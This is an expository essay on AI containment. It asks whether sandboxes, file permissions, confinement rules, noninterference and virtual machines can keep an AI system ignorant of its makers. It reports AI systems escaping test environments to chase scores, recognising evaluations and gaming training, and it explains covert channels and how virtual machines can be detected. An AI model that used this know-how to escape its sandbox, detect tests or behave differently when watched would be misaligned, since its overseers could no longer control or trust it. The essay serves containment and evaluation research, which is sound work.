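# Whether an AI system can be kept unaware of its creators by limiting its file access and its inputs and outputs

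## What it would mean for an AI system to be unaware of its creators

AI containment, or boxing, is the practice of running an AI system inside a sandbox, which limits the files, devices, programs and networks that software can reach. Developers use sandboxes mainly to limit what a system can do, but a sandbox also limits what the system can find out. In a small literature, researchers consider whether a strict enough sandbox could keep a system from learning that it has creators. "Unaware" here means only that the system lacks this information or cannot use it, and implies nothing about consciousness.

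Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, imagine a system as capable as one of the smartest humans, whose developers have trained it only to get high scores in Super Mario Brothers. It starts by running and jumping, then looks for higher scores by exploring everything else the game allows. This includes effects that humans class as bugs, which are as much a part of the system's world as electricity is of ours. Human players have already used such bugs to skip levels and to run their own code on the console, which lets them set the score to the largest number its four-byte field can hold, 2³¹ − 1, or about 2.1 billion. Some test software copies scores into a wider number format before passing them to the player, so a system might get an even higher score by escaping the emulated console into the computer underneath. It would then be running code on a server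 and, depending on the server's configuration, "might discover the existence of humanity", as well as other low-scoring games of Mario and the internet.

Nobody told this system about people. It learned about them because it had a reason to get outside the game and because there was something to read there. The question is whether file permissions and tight control over its inputs and outputs would have kept it unaware of them, even with a reason to get out. Such an escape is no longer hypothetical, since Stokel-Walker reported in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (2026) that an agent running on OpenAI models left its test environment and entered another company's systems in pursuit of a benchmark score.

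### What there is to know about one's creators

"Knowing about its creators" covers at least five separate facts that a system might hold:

- something lies outside its environment;
- something made it;
- humans made it;
- these particular people made it, for these reasons;
- they are watching.

A system need not learn them in that order. If it notices that it is shut down every time it tries a certain action, it could conclude that something is watching it, even if it doesn't know what that something is.

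An AI system can also know a fact without applying it to itself. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) gives the imagined example of Brad Pitt waking up with total amnesia and reading in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine for a serious illness. He now knows the fact, but he will not look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he may be this Brad Pitt. A language model could similarly know in detail how companies build and test language models but not use that knowledge because it does not realise that it is one. The paper therefore defines a model as situationally aware if it knows how developers build, test and release models like it, can recognise which of those stages it is in, and knows that all this applies to itself. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Richard Ngo and colleagues, 2022) also requires that the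 system be able to use such knowledge as well as have it.

Most proposals for hiding the creators hide only one of the five facts. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) propose withholding personal information about the researchers, books on psychology and negotiation, and the manuals for the system's own hardware and software. This would hide who made the system and how they think, but not that people exist. They also point out that a somewhat cleverer system could learn psychology from novels.

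As a stronger measure, the *Guidelines* describe confining the system to a virtual environment that contains as few clues as possible to anything beyond it, so that the system never deduces that it is software in a larger world. The paper suggests that DeepMind's Atari-playing program was arguably already confined this way. But an Atari game has points, lives and levels, and a player able to wonder where these come from would have good reason to suspect a designer.

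A third idea comes from a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy*. One participant suggests training a science-only AI only on inputs that would be just as likely if "octopus minds made of organosilicon" had built it. If this could be done, the AI could not tell that its makers were human, though it could still tell that it had makers. The same discussion includes the concession that an AI without the wealth of human knowledge would be much less useful.

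Babcock and colleagues want every container to have tripwires, which are monitors that shut the system down when it misbehaves, and they want the system to be unable to inspect them closely. This hides how the makers watch the system, but a system that had read anything about containment would still assume it was being watched.

### Three reasons for not knowing

A system can be unaware of something because the information never reaches it, because it cannot extract the information from what does reach it, or because it lacks the concepts needed to represent it.

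A pocket calculator has no concept of a maker, or of anything besides numbers. Its key presses carry some information about people, since the sums in a tax return look different from those in a physics exercise, and a hesitant user leaves longer gaps between keys. But this information doesn't make the calculator aware of its maker, and neither would connecting it to a national library.

A chess program's input can contain information about people. A human opponent's moves reflect the person who chose them, for example in blunders made under time pressure and in openings that go in and out of fashion. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched through positions and scored them, but it had no procedure for inferring from the moves who its opponent was. Babcock and colleagues give it as an example of a narrow program, superhuman at chess but worse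 than a person at tic-tac-toe. If its engineers had left their life stories in a readable file on the same disk, Deep Blue would still have been unaware of them, so restricting access to the file would have made no difference.

A language model has the concept of a creator and is good at extracting information from text. If it cannot name the engineer who started it this morning, that is probably because the name appears nowhere in its training data, the text it has received today or any file it can open. It will remain unable to name the engineer until somebody types the name or it has enough clues to infer it.

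Limits on files, inputs and outputs act mainly through the first of these causes, by keeping information from reaching the system. The calculator and the chess program would be unaware of their creators even without a sandbox, so the many programs like them are not evidence that sandboxes hide anything. That evidence has to come from systems that could use the information if they had it. A system may also change category while it runs. The Mario player starts with no concept of a server and acquires one by experimenting with the game.

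### Where the parts of a modern system sit

In the container that Babcock and colleagues sketched in 2016, the AI runs in the innermost layer and the outer layers confine it. Developers now arrange many language-model agents differently, which changes what a sandbox can hide.

The core of such a system is its weights, the numbers set by training that determine how the neural network responds. They are stored on a provider's specialised chips, where a program uses them to compute a continuation of the input text, called the prompt. The prompt usually begins with instructions from the developer that the user may not see. The model does not open files itself, but writes a tool call, which is a request for another program to do so. A controlling program, called the harness, runs the requested operation inside a sandbox and adds the result to the text that the model reads next.

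The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, builds its testing software, Inspect, on this plan. The institute explains in *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* that Inspect stays outside the sandbox and sends commands into it at the model's request. Even a single tool call can run partly outside the sandbox and partly inside it. According to the institute's *Sandboxing* guide, the main program handles the call, while the shell commands or Python code it sets off generally run in isolation.

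Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first ran all the parts of its agent system in one container and later separated them, partly for security. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026) calls the model and its harness the "brain" and the sandboxes and tools the "hands", and describes a log of events kept separate from both. In the old design, code that Claude had written ran in the same container as access credentials, so an attacker who could insert text into the model's input only had to get the model to read its own environment. In the new design, the credentials for outside services stay in a vault that the sandbox cannot reach, and an intermediary program uses them on the model's behalf. The brain receives only a string of text from a hand, whether the hand is a container, a phone or a Pokémon emulator.

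Information gets into a language model through training, which puts it into the weights, through prompts from developers and users, and through the results that tools return. File permissions inside the sandbox govern only the tool results. The Institute's protocol describes three kinds of isolation, covering which tools the model may use, how well the host machine is protected and what the network lets through. All three concern what the model can do. Even if an operator locked down every file in the sandbox, the model would still know whatever it had learned about AI companies from its training text.

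### Bits, priors and channels

Three terms from information theory and statistics help measure how much an AI system could learn about its creators. The first is the bit, the amount of information that halves a set of equally likely possibilities. If a system considers eight laboratories equally likely to have built it, three bits are enough to identify the right one, because they narrow the eight to four, then two, then one. Even a long message carries no bits about which laboratory built the system if it would have been the same for all eight.

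A prior is how a reasoner weighs the possibilities before it sees the data. The data then multiply the odds. Suppose a system starts at even odds between human makers and octopus makers, then receives an input that is four times as likely if the makers are human. Its odds move to four to one in favour of human makers, a probability of 80 per cent. The octopus rule requires this multiplier always to be exactly one, which leaves the odds where they began. A system that starts out 99 per cent sure its makers are human will still be 99 per cent sure if it receives only neutral inputs. A possibility with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the data, which is roughly the calculator's position.

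A channel is any path along which information travels. Input channels lead into the system, and output channels lead out of it. Either kind can be covert, which means it carries information although nobody intended it to, as the time an operation takes can do. Babcock and colleagues include communicating by radio interference, reading deleted files from a disk's free space, and storing information from one test to the next among the things a container should rule out.

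### Why developers would want an ignorant system

One motive is to get reliable test results. A model that knows it is being tested, and knows how the test works, can behave well during the test and differently after release. Berglund and colleagues describe this possibility as a silent failure of the test. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a related problem in training, which he calls "training-gaming". A system does this when it understands the process that is training it and aims to do well by that process's measures, like an engineer who works for good performance reviews rather than good widgets. By this definition, a system that does not understand its training process cannot game it.

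Current models are far from this kind of ignorance. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed twelve models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. A model that recognises a test when asked may not raise the matter unprompted, but some do. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) recounts how, partway through a web-research test, Claude Opus 4.6 guessed which benchmark it was taking.

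It is less clear how much this recognition changes behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one experiment in which adding or removing test-related reasoning changed how often models acted covertly. It cites another, on reasoning models with downloadable weights, in which the same kind of change had at most a small effect on their answers. Still, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model because the model seemed to recognise the test.

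The other motive is to give a hostile system less information it could use. Babcock and colleagues expect a wide range of advanced systems to develop certain subgoals, several of which depend on what the system knows. Systems that know they are being tested will probably want to pass, even if they lack the property being tested for, and systems that know or guess that there is an outside world will probably want to influence it. A system could also use details about the staff to manipulate them, and manuals to attack the machine. The *Guidelines* argue that hiding information is easier here than in ordinary computer security, because the researchers control everything that a contained system learns from. That was more accurate for a game-playing system in 2017 than it is for a model trained on more text than its makers could ever read.

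Keeping an AI system ignorant of people can interfere with value learning, one route to a safe system, in which the system works out what people want and helps them get it. Value learning requires a great deal of information about people, and Babcock and colleagues recognize that the system could also use this information to manipulate them. They hope that some subset of the information might be enough for value learning but not for manipulation. They still expect value learning to weaken the case for hiding information, and they would rely more on other safeguards to compensate.

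Much of the older work on containment limits outputs instead. The *Guidelines* give the example of a system that may answer only a few yes/no questions, with its answers securely shuffled so that it cannot use them to manipulate whoever reads them. Such a system might know everything about its makers but be able to do very little with that knowledge. Limiting what the system receives, which some writers call input boxing, may leave it free to act but gives it little information to act on.

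In practice the two overlap, because a system that can act and see what happens is running experiments. The *Guidelines* warn that a system able to experiment may figure out its environment "the hard way, as humanity has". The Mario player's only outputs were button presses, and it learned how the console worked from what each press did to the screen.

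## What file permissions and privilege levels hide, and what they leave readable

The simplest way to keep information from a program is to stop it from opening the file that contains the information. Every major operating system can do this, because people who share a computer may want to keep their files private from each other. Developers now use the same controls to restrict AI agents, although the controls were designed to guard against prying users and faulty software, not programs that might try to find out who made them.

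### How the computer decides whether a program may open a file

A processor runs software at different privilege levels. The kernel, the core of the operating system, runs at a high level and can access all memory and every device. Ordinary programs run at a low level, where the processor stops them from accessing the disk directly. To read a file, a program therefore has to request its contents from the kernel through a system call.

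Suppose that a program on a Linux machine asks to open the file `/home/hana/staff.txt` for reading. The kernel then goes through these steps:

1. It looks up the program's user identity, a number that the program normally inherits from whoever started it, and the groups to which that user belongs.
2. It follows the path one folder at a time, checking at each folder that this user may pass through.
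3. At the file, it looks at the permission list. In its basic form the list names an owner and a group, and records separately whether the owner, the group's members and everybody else may read, write or run the file.
4. It applies the first entry that fits the user and ignores the rest.
5. If that entry allows reading, the kernel returns a file descriptor, a number that the program uses for all its later reads. If not, the kernel returns the error "permission denied".

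The administrator account, called root on Linux, bypasses most of these checks, so whether a program can read a file depends on the program's privilege level as well as the file's permissions. Privilege level also determines whether a program can read the disk directly. Deleting a file removes its name and permissions but often leaves its data on the disk, where a program running as root can still read it, though an ordinary program can't. For this reason, Babcock and colleagues include deleted files among the unintended inputs they want a container to block.

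Windows works similarly. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, the OpenAI engineer David Wiesen explains that Windows gives every user and group a security identifier, lists what each identifier may do to each file, and gives every running program a token that records its identity and privileges.

This procedure has two problems for someone who wants to keep a program ignorant. First, a program that is allowed to enter Hana's folder can tell from "permission denied" that `staff.txt` exists and that somebody has restricted access to it, because Linux returns a different error for a file that does not exist. Second, read permission protects only the file's contents. The same program can still look up the file's size, owner and dates, so it may learn that a user called hana owns a staff list and last changed it on Tuesday evening.

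### Layers that take more out of view

Since about 1979, Unix has had a system call named chroot that restricts a program to part of the directory tree by changing which directory serves as the top of its file system. If the new top is `/srv/box` and the program requests `/home/hana/staff.txt`, the system looks for `/srv/box/home/hana/staff.txt`. No such file exists there, so the program gets the same error as for a file that never existed, and the error doesn't reveal that the real file exists. But chroot changes only the file tree, so the program still shares the machine's host name, network and numbering of running programs.

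Linux namespaces can also hide details that file permissions leave readable. A namespace gives a group of programs a private copy of one of the kernel's tables, and there are separate kinds for the file tree, running programs, the network, user identities and the host name. A program in a full set of namespaces may have process number 1, the host name "sandbox", no other programs visible to it and no network. Containers use namespaces, and so does bubblewrap, the tool that both OpenAI's coding agent Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code use on Linux. Programs inside still share the machine's kernel, so they can usually read its version, the processor model and the time since the machine started.

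A system-call filter, such as Linux's seccomp, limits which requests a program may make to the operating system. It can block a whole type of request, such as opening any more files. It cannot easily allow one file and forbid another, because it can check the numbers passed with a request but not the file name that one of those numbers points to. Developers therefore combine it with the other layers.

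Capability systems give a program no access by default and then add specific rights. In Capsicum, which comes with the FreeBSD operating system, a program that has entered capability mode can no longer use any global name, such as a path from the top of the file tree, a process number or a network address. It can use only the descriptors it already holds, each with a fixed set of rights. A program that decodes images can run with one descriptor for the picture and one for the result, and cannot even refer to Hana's folder. This is about as ignorant as access control can keep a program on a shared machine. However, the system provides a call that reports whether a program is in capability mode, and a special error code for forbidden requests, so the program can find out that something exists outside its reach, even if it knows nothing about what is there.

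A virtual machine runs a separate operating system, called the guest, with its own kernel, disk and list of users. Hana's files are not on the guest's disk and she has no account there, so the guest needs no rule to hide them. But people wrote the guest's operating system, and it includes manuals, credits and licence texts. A standard Linux installation also has a file that lists the world's countries by name, to help users set the clock. A virtual machine that looks empty can therefore hide one engineer completely and still contain a good deal of information about humanity.

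Babcock and colleagues thought in 2016 that none of these mechanisms was adequate alone and that developers should layer them. Researchers were then still finding vulnerabilities in seccomp and in the leading virtual machine products. Graphics processors, on which most AI software depends, were especially weak because they shared memory with the host system and lacked ordinary processors' protections. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) report that limits of this general kind have since failed with advanced models.

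### "No read up"

The formal statement of ignorance by access control comes from David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, who worked on computer security for the US Air Force in the early 1970s. They wanted one machine to hold documents of several degrees of secrecy without leaks between them. In their model every program *s* has a clearance L(*s*) and every file *o* has a classification L(*o*), and two rules apply:

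- *s* may read *o* only if L(*s*) ≥ L(*o*), known as "no read up";
- *s* may write to *o* only if L(*o*) ≥ L(*s*), known as "no write down".

In the full version, a level consists of a rank and a set of subject categories. One level is at least as high as another if its rank is at least as high and its categories include all of the other's.

The ban on writing down stops a program with a high clearance from reading a secret and copying it into a file that everybody may read. Suppose the AI system is at the low level and all information about its makers is at the high level. Under both rules, any program that reads this information has a high clearance, so it can write only to high files, which only high programs can read. The information stays at the high level through any number of steps, provided that nobody changes the labels and no covert channel, such as the timing of operations, leaks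 it. The argument makes no assumption about how clever the AI system is.

The model is hard to apply. Somebody has to label every file correctly, and a source file with an engineer's name in a comment belongs at both levels, because it contains information about the makers and the system needs it for its work. A worse difficulty is that the makers have to write to a level below their own when they write the system's code and prompt and choose its tasks. Practical versions of the model deal with such cases by declaring certain programs and people trusted and exempting them from the rule. An archive of military documents can work with few exemptions, but everything in an AI system's enclosure arrived through one.

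Windows has a similar built-in rule called "no write up". According to Wiesen, Windows ranks files and programs by integrity level, and a program cannot write to a file at a higher level than its own, even if the file's own permission list would allow it. The rule keeps untrustworthy programs from changing important files, but it does not stop them from reading those files.

### What a program can still read where it is allowed to be

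Even a carefully restricted AI system has to be left something to read. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives a good idea of the range. It lists 599 things that an agent might accomplish on a computer and identifies which of them three coding agents could do under 13 configurations. Of these, 146 concern files and their contents, 107 the environment in which programs run, 99 software development and delivery, 83 the host machine, network and services, 62 business applications and records, 57 identity and access, and 45 data systems.

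One category of 20 covers the system environment, and 17 of its entries only read information. That information includes the date and time, the host name, the language settings, the logged-in user's name and groups, the kernel version, how long the machine has been running, its hardware identifiers and the environment variables. Environment variables are named values, such as the location of the user's home folder, that a program receives from whatever started it. They often include passwords for online services.

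Other entries show how a program can learn about restricted locations from ones it is allowed to read. A symbolic link is a small file that points to another, and a program can read where it points without access to the target. Some systems keep an index of file names for quick searching, which can reveal the path of a file that the program isn't allowed to open. The catalogue also includes reading earlier commands from a shell's history and extracting readable text from compiled software.

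An agent keeps much of its ability to read when a configuration removes other abilities. Codex can have a second model, the Guardian, review risky requests. The Guardian's developers configured its permission profile as read-only, but Chen and colleagues found that it could still accomplish 134 of the 599 entries by itself, 104 of them reads. Google's Gemini CLI has a planning mode that removes the shell, the tool for running arbitrary commands. Removing it cut the achievable entries from 552 to 76. Deleting files became impossible, but an assistant with only reading and searching tools could still carry out 69 of the reads.

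The planning mode of a third agent, OpenCode, blocks the built-in file editor but leaves the shell available, so OpenCode could accomplish the same 537 entries in both of its modes. Chen and colleagues conclude that a control makes something unavailable only if it closes every route to it. Their figures cover what agents can do and don't estimate how often they would do it. But the conclusion applies even more strongly to knowledge, since the same fact about a person can appear in dozens of files.

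### How the sandboxes of coding agents treat reading

Codex and Claude Code both restrict writing and network access much more tightly than reading. According to Wiesen, Codex can by default read files almost anywhere on the user's computer, but it can write only in the folder where the user started it and use the internet only if the user allows it. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes three common modes (read-only, workspace-write and full access), and Codex can read files in all of them. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* confirms that the network stays off in workspace-write mode until the user turns it on.

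Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. When a user turns it on, shell commands can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any others the user has added, according to Anthropic's documentation. They can reach only internet domains on an approved list, which starts empty. But they can read the entire computer except for certain denied directories, and Anthropic warns that this includes files containing passwords and keys. The sandbox applies only to shell commands. Claude's built-in tool for reading files follows separate permission rules, and in manual mode it asks the user before reading outside the starting folder. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* says the most common mistake is to assume that the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads.

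This design has a sound reason. In an earlier version of the documentation, Anthropic explained that the file and network limits depend on each other. Without the network limits, an agent under an attacker's control could send out the user's secret keys, and without the file limits, it could tamper with the system to regain network access. On this view, a read does little harm as long as nothing can leave. If the goal is to keep the agent ignorant, however, the read itself is the failure, and blocking the network afterwards would not undo it.

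OpenAI's work on Windows shows how much restricting an agent can differ from hiding information from it. To make the firewall apply only to the agent's commands, Wiesen and colleagues had to run those commands under separate user accounts. On Windows, one user normally cannot read another's profile folder, so the change hid the developer's personal files from the agent as a side effect. The engineers treated this as a defect and added a setup step that lets the new accounts read the real user's profile and the main system and program folders. They also named the accounts CodexSandboxOffline and CodexSandboxOnline, so looking up the current user name shows the agent the product's name and that it is in a sandbox, and strongly hints at whether it has a network connection.

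Wiesen's team had considered stronger enclosures. AppContainer, a Windows feature, grants each application only the resources it has declared in advance, and Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine. Either would have hidden far more. The team rejected AppContainer because a coding agent cannot say in advance which tools it will need, and the virtual machine because Codex has to work on the user's real files with the user's real tools. (Windows Sandbox is also missing from the Home edition of Windows.)

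Users can narrow what these agents read. OpenAI's *Permissions* gives an example profile, "workspace-only", that blocks reading the rest of the disk except for a minimal set of system folders, which the agent needs to use common tools. Anthropic offers a setting that blocks shell commands from reading home folders and other places where users keep files. Neither company presents these settings as a way to keep a model from knowing about its makers, and other features reveal the restrictions to the model. When Claude Code's sandbox blocks a network connection, for example, the result that Claude receives includes the name of the blocked host, so that the model can work out what went wrong and perhaps ask to run the command outside the sandbox. The model also learns from this result that it is working within limits somebody set.

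### An agent confined to one project folder

Suppose Hana works for an AI company and is testing a new agent on a small program that extracts totals from invoices. She limits the agent to the folder `/home/hana/invoices` and the system files its tools need. The table shows what the agent can still read there.

| Item | What the agent could conclude | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Path of the folder | The user's login name is hana | Showing the folder to the agent under a neutral path |
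| User and host names | Who started it; a host called `eval-laptop-07` suggests a test | A neutral account and a private host name |
| Environment variables | Home folder, installed tools, online services that Hana uses | A setting that passes on only chosen variables |
| Time zone and language | Somebody in Britain set up the machine | Universal time and a neutral language setting |
| File dates | Hana's working hours and holidays, and how recent the project is | Copying every file with the same date |
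| Version history | Names, e-mail addresses, times and reasons for each change | Leaving out the history folder |
| Comments in the code | Colleagues' names, plans and complaints | Stripping the comments |
| Licence notices in libraries | Names of programmers, companies and universities, with years | Stripping the notices |
| The agent's settings folder | Which product it is part of | Keeping the settings somewhere else |
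| Sample invoices | People trade, use money and live at addresses | Leaving them out |

The agents' own settings handle environment variables better than the other items. *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a Codex setting that passes on all the variables, a core set or none, and can then filter them by name. Vaughan's example configuration removes the variables for several cloud services but keeps HOME and LANG, which on Hana's machine would contain her login name and her language. Claude Code can delete a listed variable before each sandboxed command, or mask it. Anthropic explains that when a variable is masked, the command receives a placeholder, and a program outside the sandbox substitutes the real password in requests to approved sites. The variable's name stays readable, and a name like GH_TOKEN suggests that somebody has an account with the code-hosting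 site GitHub.

Both products protect their settings folders against changes but not against reading. Codex keeps the `.codex` folder inside a project read-only, and Claude Code's sandbox stops commands from writing to the settings files in `.claude`. An agent that could edit these files might loosen its own limits, but reading them does no damage.

File permissions do little to hide the other facts in the table, because they apply to a whole file and most of these facts are mixed in with something useful. Hana can make the version history unreadable, but then the agent can't see why a colleague changed a line last year. If she strips the comments, the code becomes harder to understand. If she gives every file the same date, some build tools can no longer tell which parts of the program need rebuilding. Many open-source licences also require anyone who passes on a copy to keep the copyright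 notice.

Removing one item also leaves the fact readable from others. If Hana switches the machine to universal time, each entry in the version history still records the local offset, which moves by an hour when British clocks change. If she deletes the history, the file timestamps still cluster between nine and six. If she resets the timestamps, the sample invoices still have London postcodes. To hide the fact, she would have to find every trace of it, since one she overlooked would be enough to reveal it.

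She could probably hide her name, her employer and her city with patience. Hiding that people exist seems much harder, because the agent's task is to read bills that people send each other. Even if she gave it a different task, the programming language would still have English keywords, and the libraries would still have function names that somebody chose for other people to read.

### Knowledge that needs no file

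All these controls act on tool calls, but a model can use what is already in its weights without making one. If Hana asks the agent which company makes Claude Code, it can answer without requesting anything that the kernel on her laptop could block.

The provider can put a permission list on the file that holds the weights, which may stop an agent's commands from copying it. But the program that computes the model's answers has to read that file, so what the model learned in training can still appear in those answers. Locking a file also doesn't remove text already in the prompt. If Hana locks `staff.txt` after the agent has read it, the names are still in the conversation, and the model can go on using them.

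How much the leftover files in the folder reveal also depends on the model's weights. A model that learned about Claude Code in training can tell from the name `.claude` which company's product it is probably running in, while a program without that knowledge could not.

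## How the machine itself gives information away

A program can learn about its surroundings without opening a file. Suppose Hana has stripped the names, dates and comments from the invoices folder, but her agent still shares a computer with the rest of her work. The agent's calculations slow down when she starts a video call at nine and speed up again when she goes home at six. If the agent can time its own work, it could infer that something else uses the machine during office hours. File permissions cannot prevent this because the agent doesn't get the timing from a file.

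### Lampson's confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, worked out how a program can leak information through the machine that runs it. He imagined a customer who runs somebody else's program, the service, on confidential data. The service needs the data to do its job, and the customer wants to stop it from passing the data on to its owner. Lampson, then at Xerox, described three kinds of channel through which the data could escape:

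- A storage channel is anything that the service can change and its owner can later read, such as a file.
- A legitimate channel is one that the service needs for its work, such as its bill. The owner has to see the bill, and the service could encode a few bits of the customer's data in the amount.
- A covert channel is one that nobody meant to carry information. The service could alternate between heavy and light use of the machine, for example, and another program could read the pattern from its own speed.

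Some storage channels are hard to recognise. Many systems stop programs from writing to a file while another program has it open. A service that is only allowed to read files can still signal a one by opening a certain file and a zero by leaving it closed. The owner's program reads the bit by trying to write to that file. With two more files to synchronise the programs, the service can send a stream of bits.

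Lampson proposed several rules for closing these channels. A confined program should keep no memory from one call to the next. Under *total isolation*, it also calls no other program. This would be enough, but he thought it impractical, because even using the disk requires calling the operating system. Under *transitivity*, the program may call others as long as each is either trusted or confined. Under *masking*, the customer decides everything that goes into the legitimate and covert channels. The customer might work out the bill in advance from a price list, and the operating system might hold the program to a fixed pace by slowing it down or adding unnecessary disk accesses.

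These rules work only if somebody has found all the channels. Lampson thought there was probably no rigorous way to do that in any system of even moderate complexity, and he said his own examples were only the ones he could think of. A rule that closes one channel can also open another, as Saltzer (1975) pointed out in *A Note on Lipner's Comment on the Confinement Problem* about a rule that gives each new file the secrecy level of the most secret file its creator has read. The computer scientist Richard Kemmerer later made the search more systematic. His method, which Purdue University's *Information Flow, Confinement & Covert Channels* explains, uses a table of shared resources and the operations that can read or change them, but the table leaves out any resource that nobody thought of.

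### Information that travels inwards

Lampson worried about a confined program leaking a secret to somebody outside, whereas Hana wants to stop the AI system from learning a secret that everybody else has. Lampson's rules confine whatever holds the secret, so here they would have to confine everything on the machine except the AI system, including the operating system, the monitoring software and the video calls.

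According to an account on Multicians, a site about the early time-sharing system Multics, any resource that programs share dynamically is a channel, because one program may get a different result, or wait longer, depending on what another is doing. This is true whichever program has the secret. Proctor and Neumann (1992), in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, likewise note that covert channels can contaminate protected data in the same way they can leak it.

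Hana gives away less because she is not trying to send anything. Lampson's service can send exact data, such as an account number, using a code agreed with its owner. Hana's video calls follow no code, so they can show when she works but not what is in `staff.txt`. Proctor and Neumann mention this kind of leak, which needs no planted program at the sending end and typically shows how busy the system is.

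But Hana's habits repeat, and a long-running agent can observe them many times. Noise slows a channel down but doesn't close it. Proctor and Neumann give the example of a channel that delivers one bit every thousand seconds and gets a quarter of them wrong. A listener receives its first answer to a yes-or-no question after about 17 minutes, and needs about five hours of repeated answers to be 99 per cent sure. Similarly, an agent could find out over a month whether the machine is busier on weekdays. Lampson's rule against memory helps here because an agent that starts afresh with every task can't compare one day with another.

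### A clock that counts only the program's own work

Lipner (1975), in *A Comment on the Confinement Problem*, argued that covert channels such as system load depend on programs' perception of time. According to Purdue University's summary, Lipner proposed showing each program a virtual time that depends only on its own activity. Such a clock might advance by one millisecond for every million instructions the program completes. If Hana's video call halved the agent's speed, the clock would also run at half speed, and the agent would measure the same speed as before.

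Lipner was unsure whether this was possible, because people who use a system also have a sense of time outside it. The service's owner, for example, could look at a wristwatch. An AI system can't check the time independently, so the idea should work better for keeping information from it, unless it has a network connection or a user's message reveals the time of day, as "good morning" does.

The bigger problem is that closing the covert channels slows the system down. Lipner expected a "direct and unreasonable performance penalty", and thought closing them might be impossible where programs share physical resources. Even with a virtual clock, the agent could measure time by counting how much of one job it finishes while it waits for another, so every wait has to look the same too. If a disk takes between 5 and 50 milliseconds to answer, depending on who else is using it, the system has to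 hold back every answer until 50 milliseconds have passed.

A virtual clock can also reveal that somebody built the environment. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of AI agents in invented work scenarios, describes a group of agents that recognised their surroundings as simulated, mostly because the clock advanced with each tool call. These agents already knew how clocks normally behave, which a system that had never encountered another clock would not. Even after recognising the simulation, they did not treat the people or the data in the scenario as made up for their benefit.

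### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined exactly what it means for one party's actions to have no effect on what another party sees. They called this noninterference. In the notation of Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, a machine hides the makers' actions from the AI system if, for every *w* and *a*,

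output(run(*s*₀, *w*), *a*) = output(run(*s*₀, purge(*w*)), *a*).

Here *s*₀ is the machine's starting state, and *w* is any sequence of actions by the makers and the AI system. The function "run" gives the state the machine reaches after those actions, and "purge" deletes all the makers' actions from the sequence. The AI system then takes an action *a* to find something out, and "output" is the result it gets.

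Suppose Hana saves a file, the agent adds two numbers, Hana starts a video call, and the agent asks for the time. The purged sequence contains only the addition. With an ordinary clock, the agent may get a later time after the full sequence than after the purged one, so the machine fails the test. With Lipner's clock, the agent gets the same time after both.

A "permission denied" error can also fail the test, because it reveals that the file exists. In an example from Goguen and Meseguer, a file does not exist at the start, and the commands that create or change it must not interfere with a certain user. The system must therefore answer that user's requests as if the file did not exist, whatever anyone else has done.

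Rushby prefers noninterference to older definitions such as Bell and LaPadula's, because theirs describes a mechanism for controlling access and gives no guidance where the mechanism falls short. Noninterference describes the result, so any covert channel violates it. But the formula can only test outputs included in the model. If the model leaves out response times, a machine can pass even though those times give Hana away.

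Strict noninterference would also prevent Hana from giving the agent any work, because a new task changes what it sees. Rushby therefore adopted Haigh and Young's earlier version, in which information may travel only through named intermediaries. In one of his examples, messages may pass from the secret side of an encryption device to the public side only through the encryption itself or a bypass for addresses. Hana could similarly send all her tasks through one reviewed prompt and block every other route. What the agent learned about her would then depend on the prompt's contents.

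Even this version covers only what the makers do after the machine starts. The same starting state *s*₀ appears on both sides of the equation, so nothing in it can make the two sides differ. If the disk held Hana's life story from the beginning and she never touched the machine again, the agent could read all of it and the machine would still satisfy the formula. Purdue University's *Noninterference* lists among the definition's implicit assumptions that the initial state contains no sensitive information. A military computer can meet this assumption by starting empty and receiving its secrets later, but an AI system can't, because its makers chose its code, weights and environment before it did anything.

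McLean argues in *Security Models and Information Flow* that a proper treatment of causes has to count programs themselves as inputs. Here, that would mean comparing the machine's actual starting state with the one that different makers would have chosen. The starting state gives away information about its makers unless the organosilicon octopuses would have set up the same machine, with the same code and files.

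### Whether a virtual machine can pass for a real one

The AI's starting state includes the computer it runs on, which its makers might try to disguise. Malware analysts have long needed such a disguise, because they study suspicious programs by running them in virtual machines, and many of these programs check for signs of a virtual machine and behave harmlessly if they find any.

*Compatibility is Not Transparency* (Garfinkel, Adams and colleagues, 2007) argued that nobody could make a virtual machine indistinguishable from real hardware to a program that checks for differences. The hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines, only has to imitate a computer well enough for ordinary software to work, and its designers care more about speed than exact imitation. The paper describes three kinds of difference between the two.

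Logical differences are differences in what the hardware appears to be. VMware's virtual machines always showed the same 1990s Intel chipset, even with two much newer AMD processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. Resource differences arise because the hypervisor needs some of the machine for itself. Garfinkel's group wrote a program that measured a small table inside the processor, which appeared smaller when a hypervisor was using some of its entries. Timing differences go in both directions. Some memory accesses take up to about a thousand times as long when the hypervisor has to step in, while reading from a simulated device can be much faster than reading from a real one.

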